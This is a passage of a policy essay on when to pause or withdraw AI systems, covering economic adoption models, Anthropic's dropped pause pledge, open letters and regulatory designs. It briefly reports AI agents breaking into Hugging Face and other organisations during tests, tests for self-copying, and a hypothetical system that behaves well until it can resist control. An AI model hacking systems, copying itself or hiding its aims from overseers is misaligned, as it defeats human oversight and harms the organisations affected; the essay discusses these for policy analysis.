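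How the exit cost grows with use also matters. If it grew only in proportion to use, and research could reveal the truth, partial deployment would never be better than both waiting and full deployment.

### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. When a disaster strikes, some of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. For example, they suggest schools might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

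A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck.

Here μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss from getting stuck covers all future years. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent, so an adopting sector initially faces about a 0.5 percent chance per year of getting stuck with a harmful technology.

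Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more sectors should adopt the new technology. The next table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's formula to their two growth rates for the new technology, with the old technology improving by 2 percent a year. Yearly damages range from one to five times a sector's output.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
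|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6 percent annual growth and almost 60 at 3.8 percent. Faster growth makes the new technology more useful, but Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows at the same rate. Discounted at 4 percent a year, a loss that grows at rate g forever has a present value of 1 / (0.04 − g) times this year's loss, which is 71 times at 2.6 percent growth and 500 times at 3.8 percent. After the first few decades, this increase in the possible loss outweighs the larger gain from adopting.

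The effect is this large in large part because the growth rate is so close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 6 percent, the multiples would be 29 and 45. The result also reverses when damages are smaller than the technology's benefits, because society would then want to use the technology eventually even after a disaster. Faster growth is a reason for delay only if the harm is large and grows with capability, as we would expect under the premise that value and danger share a source.

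In this model, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, with high-damage sectors going before low-damage ones. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. A single tax on all AI use would slow adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors choose freely whether to adopt but bars high-damage sectors from adopting until the technology has a longer safety record.

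The model includes irreversibility but not full entrenchment. In the model, a sector that adopted AI last week is as likely to get stuck as one that adopted it twenty years ago. If η grew with use, early adoption would look even worse, especially in sectors that lose their old skills.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, favours early adoption much more than Acemoglu and Lensman do because he makes a different assumption about learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". In his own model, people learn only through use, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. He studies adoption both with and without irreversibility,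 so irreversibility does not explain the disagreement.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but also causes harm of 100 in each if AI is harmful. If the probability that AI is harmful is 15 percent, the first period is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so nobody would adopt AI for that period alone. But adopting it reveals whether it is harmful. If people can then stop without loss, the second period is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, and the total is 3.5. They should therefore adopt AI even though they expect it to do more harm than good in the first period, because of what they learn. At a probability of 20 percent, the total falls to −2 and adoption is no longer worthwhile.

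Gans compares each kind of learning with a world in which people learn nothing. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn | Effect on early adoption if they can stop freely | Effect on early adoption if they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
| Without use | None | Slower for optimists, none for pessimists |

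With the same benefit and harm, no discounting and no way to stop, an optimist who puts the probability of harm at 8 percent should start with about 64 percent adoption instead of 100 percent. A pessimist who puts it at 11 percent should start with about 45 percent instead of none. Limited deployment can therefore make sense even when nobody can reverse it.

Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a research summary from Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disrupted education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Laboratory tests work better when the results carry over to the outside world, as they often do for drugs. Before a model is released, evaluators can test its hacking ability, but they cannot observe how a million pupils will change their study habits.

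Even when people have to use an AI system to learn about it, limited use may be enough. OpenAI found serious faults in a long-running agent through limited use inside the company. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly favours running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than pausing.

Gans also suggests funding a wider range of AI designs. By the time a harm appears, the leading design may have improved so much that no alternative can replace it. Keeping several designs under development would provide a better substitute and so reduce the exit cost.

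In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both learning over time and learning through use. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either cares less than society about harm or captures more of the gains. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, where the regulator caps how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

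The regulator can set this cap without knowing everything the company knows. A company that is more willing than society to take risks will go slower than the cap only when it has reason to, and society would then also want it to go slower. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how high the cap should be or how to enforce it.

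They think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An adaptive limit would let a regulator respond to such an incident without deciding whether the 2023 call was right.

### A short pause late or a long one early

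Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to pause, counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching as long as

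(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. People might gain more still by waiting until the launch is safer, although some of them would die during the wait.

A late pause can be better than an early one because researchers can test the dangerous system itself, not just its weaker predecessors, and perhaps use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after the system becomes available, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts months or a few years.

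Suppose a launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and the average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying from other causes each year. Without a pause, that person has an 80 percent chance of surviving the launch. A one-year early pause that reduced the launch risk to 19 percent would lower this chance to 79 percent (0.975 × 0.81). A one-year late pause that reduced the launch risk to 10 percent would raise it to 88 percent.

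A late pause also avoids part of the entrenchment problem, because nobody outside the laboratory relies on the new system yet. But developers and lenders would have spent far more by then, and rivals might be close behind. The expected burst of safety progress is an assumption that no measurements support. Bostrom's calculations place the catastrophic risk at launch, but the break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models, so studying a much more capable system for months would also carry risk.

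In another version of the model, researchers keep testing the system, and its owners launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails. This works better than choosing a date in advance. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are "willing and able to let deployment decisions actually respond". The entrenchment argument gives reason to doubt that they will be.

He also lists ways pauses can backfire. If one comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one they need. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

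Counting only people alive today strongly affects the answer. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be best if future generations count and delay makes extinction less likely. People alive today may also care what happens to humanity after they die, which a count of their own years leaves out. Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

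### Rivals, catastrophes and fallback plans

None of these models includes competing developers. In the two-period example, suppose a firm that waits loses half of its second-period earnings to a rival that deploys immediately. If research reveals the truth, the value of waiting falls from 8 to 4, so the highest exit cost at which the firm still deploys immediately rises from 50 to 70.

Rivals can also make a firm more willing to wait. If the truth about a system emerges only through use, and a rival's system is similar, the firm can learn from the rival's customers. Waiting is then worth 4 instead of 0, and the highest exit cost the firm will accept falls from 90 to 70. Each firm might prefer that another deploy first, but the public still faces the harm from whichever firm does.

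Learning through use doesn't help if the first clear sign of danger is a system that people can no longer stop. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, twenty years without trouble reduce the probability of a coming disaster from 20 to 8 percent. But if a dangerous system would behave as well as a safe one until it could resist control, those years would provide no evidence, and the probability should stay at 20 percent. Tests that could expose hidden aims would then be much more useful than further experience with customers.

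The models also treat the difficulty of leaving as fixed, although people can change it. Governments can make leaving harder, as the Pentagon did with security reviews that slowed the replacement of Claude. They can also make it easier by paying for staff who can still work without AI, or by requiring hospitals and banks to keep a second supplier.

In the two-period example, cutting the exit cost from 80 to 30 raises the value of deploying immediately from 2 to 12. If a fallback plan that made this cut cost 3, deploying immediately would be worth 9, slightly more than the 8 from waiting for research. But users would have to pay for the plan even if the system proved safe, and the developer would have little reason to help, since it profits when customers find it hard to leave.

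## Commitments to pause made before dependence deepens

Fallback plans make stopping cheaper. Before stopping becomes expensive, a developer or government can also make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to pause or withdraw an AI system if a stated trigger occurs. The commitment is useful only if the people who made it still obey it when they have much more to lose by stopping.

### Why people break sensible promises

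Economists call this problem time inconsistency: the plan that looks best today is one that people will not want to carry out later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), with a flood plain as one example. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. People build anyway because they foresee that once the houses are up, protecting them will be worth the money and the government will build the dams.

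AI customers may reason the same way. If they expect that no government will dare to withdraw a model they rely on, they have little reason to pay for a fallback, and without fallbacks it becomes harder for a government to order the withdrawal.

Suppose a pause would prevent harm worth 100 to society, including 20 to the developer. Pausing would cost the developer 10 today, but 50 after deep adoption, when it has borrowed against its next model and customers have planned around that model.

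| | Today | After deep adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the developer avoids by pausing | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of the pause to the developer | 10 | 50 |
| Developer's net gain | +10 | −30 |
| Society's net gain | +90 | +50 |

The developer would pause today without any promise, but later it will pause only if it would lose more than 30 by breaking a promise to do so. Society would still gain from the later pause.

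A developer might make the promise anyway, because promises bring benefits early. Suppose this one brings 35 in public trust, easier recruitment and lighter regulation. Keeping it then leaves the developer 5 ahead (35 + 20 − 50), which is better than never having promised. But once the developer has the 35, it does even better by breaking its word. Outsiders who expect this will not give it the 35, so an honest developer should want somebody to be able to punish it for breaking a promise.

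The penalty also has to be likely. If the developer thinks it has an even chance of persuading everyone that the trigger never occurred, the penalty must exceed 60 to have the same effect.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best-known promise of this kind was in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If the company became able to build models that it could not protect, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

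The pledge covered training and new releases, and Anthropic wrote that its commitments did not alter current uses of Claude. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, the company called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

Some of the triggers were precise. A model reached level 3 if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help, either as it was or after further work costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost. The trigger for misuse was looser, since it depended on whether access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe.

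Anthropic loosened the policy in October 2024. A model that passed the self-copying test would now undergo more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards, because the company had decided that the abilities tested did not justify those safeguards. It also doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush.

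The first version of Anthropic's RSP let the company relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the second version widened this exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the pledge depended on rivals' behaviour.

According to Anthropic (2026), the policy's level 3 standard led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

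### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general pledge to pause. Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

The company also said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and stronger models come out before such studies finish.

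Governments had not helped as Anthropic had hoped, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, it was not currently possible to protect model weights from the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research:

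- Anthropic is clearly ahead, and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- Every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs.

The first commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither commitment applies in a close race where at least one rival is careless, the situation that worries people most. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause in other cases, and the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

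A developer that defines its own triggers can change them substantially, as Anthropic did with its trigger for automated AI research. Under its 2025 policy, one threshold was a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that a model had done so. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with a higher threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

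By July the test had changed again. Anthropic would now count the threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the overall rate of progress. It would not count a case in which progress was much faster than it would have been without AI but other obstacles kept the actual rate from rising, because, the company said, the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks. That is close to the threshold, but overall progress is a broader measure, so people could argue for months about whether the threshold had been met.

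### What the critics said

Many of the critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. He argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

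Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. That is a fair defence of what he wrote, but it does not help people who relied on what his colleagues told them. Some commenters said they had seen people choose careers partly because of the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but had seen few specific examples.

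Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. The new policy requires regular reports on the company's risks, which could make such admissions easier. Williams and Freund still think dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs.

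Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge does not prove that economic dependence leads developers to break promises to pause. The company did have more to lose from a pause, since its revenue was rising fast at the time. But it blamed its rivals, and a developer with few customers could have given the same explanation. It also rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it never had to decide whether to keep the pledge when a pause was due.

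Anthropic could evidently bear the penalty for changing its mind. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. Customers who want working code may not care what a company once promised about future models. Anthropic still showed restraint without the pledge, delaying its next model nine months later although it was not bound to.

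### Preparing to slow down together

In late July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints it and reports 1,224 signatures. The signatories, who included Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing frontier AI, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

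By an early count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

Asking only for preparation made the letter easier to sign, since people can want the ability to pause without agreeing on when to use it. It also required nobody to give anything up. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time but thought the letter badly understated the danger. Mowshowitz defends the soft wording as necessary to get so many signatures.

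In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each developer.
2. Companies coordinate the pace of progress.
3. Countries cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to ANI. Evaluators inside a company could make it harder to deny that a trigger has occurred. METR's stay at Anthropic moved toward this arrangement, but redactions in its findings limited what others could check. If evaluators can observe a training run but not stop it, the developer still decides whether to stop it.

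Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and, according to NDTV Profit, has no legal force. In terms of the numerical example, a company that ignored it would lose some goodwill with the administration, and that goodwill may or may not be worth 30.

### Who decides and what stops

Laws can impose larger penalties than disappointed supporters can. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If each unit in the example is $100 million, breaking the promise has to cost more than $3 billion, or 3,000 such fines. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law punishes a company more readily for secretly ignoring its promise than for openly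 withdrawing it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover for refusing. For Anthropic in 2026, the maximum fine would be about $138 million, based on 2025 turnover of $4.6 billion. The maximum would rise as the company grew, but with a one-year lag.

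Other proposals would rely less on judging each model. Aguirre would close the "gates" to more dangerous systems, partly by capping the computation that anyone may use to train or run a model. Officials can measure computation more easily than danger. But a fixed cap weakens as programmers learn to do more with the same chips. If efficiency tripled every year, a model trained at the cap two years from now would match one trained today with nine times as much computation.

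Researchers at MIRI want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI development internationally, before they agree on whether to use it. Inspections and chip tracking would then already be in place in an emergency, but someone would still have to decide to act.

Individual researchers could also make conditional pledges. Each might promise to stop frontier work if a stated danger appeared and at least half of their colleagues had made the same promise. The second condition would protect them from giving up their jobs for nothing, but the pledge would never take effect if no more people signed it than signed the July letter. It would also become less effective as AI took over more of the research, because a walkout would then stop less of the work.

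| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | Capabilities outgrow safeguards | Anthropic | Lost trust | Training or release of new models |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Weak safety case while ahead, or weaker precautions than uniformly careful rivals | Anthropic | Lost trust | Development and deployment |
| SB 53 | Developer breaks its own framework | California | Up to $1 million per violation | Nothing automatically |
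| EU AI Act | Commission finds action necessary | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover | Possibly models already in use |
| Computing cap | A model exceeds a set amount of computation | Regulator | Set by law | The largest models |
| MIRI's off switch | Governments agree to use it | Governments | Set by agreement | Frontier development internationally |
| Researchers' pledge | Stated danger and enough signatures | Each researcher | Colleagues' disapproval | Signatories' work |

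Most of these seven designs concern new models. The European law deals most directly with a warning about a model that hospitals and banks already use.

Any of these commitments could require a slowdown instead of a full stop. Working at half speed for a year delays progress by about as much as stopping for six months, but it keeps more of the staff and chips busy, so lenders and investors may tolerate it better. A slowdown is harder to verify, though, because a company can dispute how fast it would otherwise have gone, while an inspector can see whether a training run has stopped.

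### Making the promise cheaper to keep

Lowering the cost of a late pause, like increasing the penalty for not pausing, can make a developer keep its commitment. If the cost fell from 50 to 35, a penalty just above 15 would be enough. If it fell below 20, the developer would again pause without a penalty.

For a pause on new models, most of that saving has to come from how the developer is financed. A developer could borrow less against models it has not trained, or agree with lenders to suspend repayments if a safety trigger occurs. Lenders would charge more for loans that allow suspension, so the developer would start paying for the risk of a pause while still deciding how much to build.

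Users need to prepare for a model to be withdrawn. A hospital could keep a second supplier's model approved and test it on real work every few months. A replacement that exists only in a contract may need weeks of security checks, as the Pentagon found. If the second model might share the fault that prompted the withdrawal, the hospital also needs people who can still do the work without either model.

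Those people need practice working without AI. US aviation regulators have encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because constant use of the autopilot can weaken their skills. A hospital could have doctors write a share of discharge letters unaided each week. If it sends 1,000 letters a week and 5 percent of them took an extra 15 minutes, the practice would take 12.5 hours of doctors' time a week. That is little time for one task, but a hospital with a hundred automated tasks would have to choose which ones were important enough to practice.

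Governments could also make approvals expire. If a regulator approved a model for use in hospitals for one year at a time, anyone who wanted to keep it would have to win a renewal, and a regulator who was unsure could let the approval lapse. Japan's reactors stayed off partly because restarting them required several agreements. An expiry date would similarly mean that use of an AI model stopped by default unless its approval was renewed.

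However, expiry dates only work if officials enforce them. Trump repeatedly extended the deadline for TikTok, and officials under pressure from hospitals might renew every model without reviewing it. If a model's approval did lapse, patients could be left without a service. Regulators would therefore do better to stagger the dates and require a working fallback before granting the first approval, when refusing it would still cause little disruption.

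### Wrong triggers and dangerous powers

People who set a trigger early may choose the wrong danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave precise tests for self-copying, but the company later decided that self-copying did not need the stronger safeguards. Hacking never became a formal risk category. The company listed it as under "active assessment" until February 2026, when it removed the reference. Claude broke into three organisations during tests that same year.

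An early trigger can also be too sensitive. If the harm of 100 in the example may never happen, the probability of harm needed to justify a pause rises from 10 percent today to 50 percent after deep adoption. A rule written today to pause at 10 percent would stop developers too often after deep adoption, so some of their later reluctance to pause would be justified.

Letting the trigger rise with the cost of pausing would fix the calculation but bring back the original problem, since the developer could always say that stopping had become too expensive. It would be safer to let an independent body revise the trigger on a fixed schedule and to bar changes while a possible breach is under investigation.

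Vague triggers have the opposite weakness. Anthropic's current policy depends on whether a developer can make a "strong argument" for safety, and the company concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as one. Such a standard can cover new dangers that nobody listed in 2023, but a developer under pressure will find its own arguments stronger than a critic would. A vague standard is therefore more suitable when someone other than the developer judges the argument.

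That judge would probably be a government, which could misuse the power to halt AI development. It might stop a company that had criticised it and leave a friendlier one alone. This worry is plausible, because a federal judge found one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic to be unlawful retaliation. Published triggers and quick court review would limit such abuse, though they might slow the response to a real emergency.

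### Carlsmith on whether restraint is feasible

In the tenth essay of his series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith strongly favours "building the brakes", so that people can slow AI if they get stronger evidence of danger. He thinks restraint is more feasible within a country than between countries, although he is fairly pessimistic about both. He now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

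Within a country, Carlsmith wants the government to make it illegal to go ahead with dangerous systems until a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear safety standards. He expects safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, which is far more than AI companies have to provide now.

No equivalent authority exists above countries, and creating one might be dangerous in itself. Carlsmith's greatest concerns include the way international restraint tends to concentrate power over AI development in a few hands, and the risk of unwisely giving ground to authoritarian states. But he does not think rivalry makes cooperation irrational. He illustrates this with a country that faces these chances of extinction:

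| What happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| It builds superintelligence first | 50% |
| Its rival builds superintelligence first | 60% |
| Neither rushes | 10% |

If the rival is racing, the country has a reason to race too, because winning lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent. But racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent if the rival is holding back, so holding back is probably better in that case. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, so promises to stop if the other side stops can be worth keeping even without a penalty. These promises fail if either side cannot check what the other is doing, or if one government does not believe in the danger.

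Carlsmith also prefers to think of restraint as something closer to an industry-wide responsible scaling policy than a single long pause. Each stage would have new safety requirements and a realistic way to meet them. Waiting also has risks, such as pandemics or nuclear war that safe superintelligence might help prevent. By his rough estimate, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite achievable for several years, but perhaps not for decades. Demanding formal proof of safety before restarting could therefore be a mistake.

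He argues that political will, which he calls the first and most central bottleneck, could grow quickly as AI starts to transform the world and affects people's lives more directly. But firms and governments would be arranging more of their work around AI at the same time, so stopping it might become more expensive as the public became more willing to do so.
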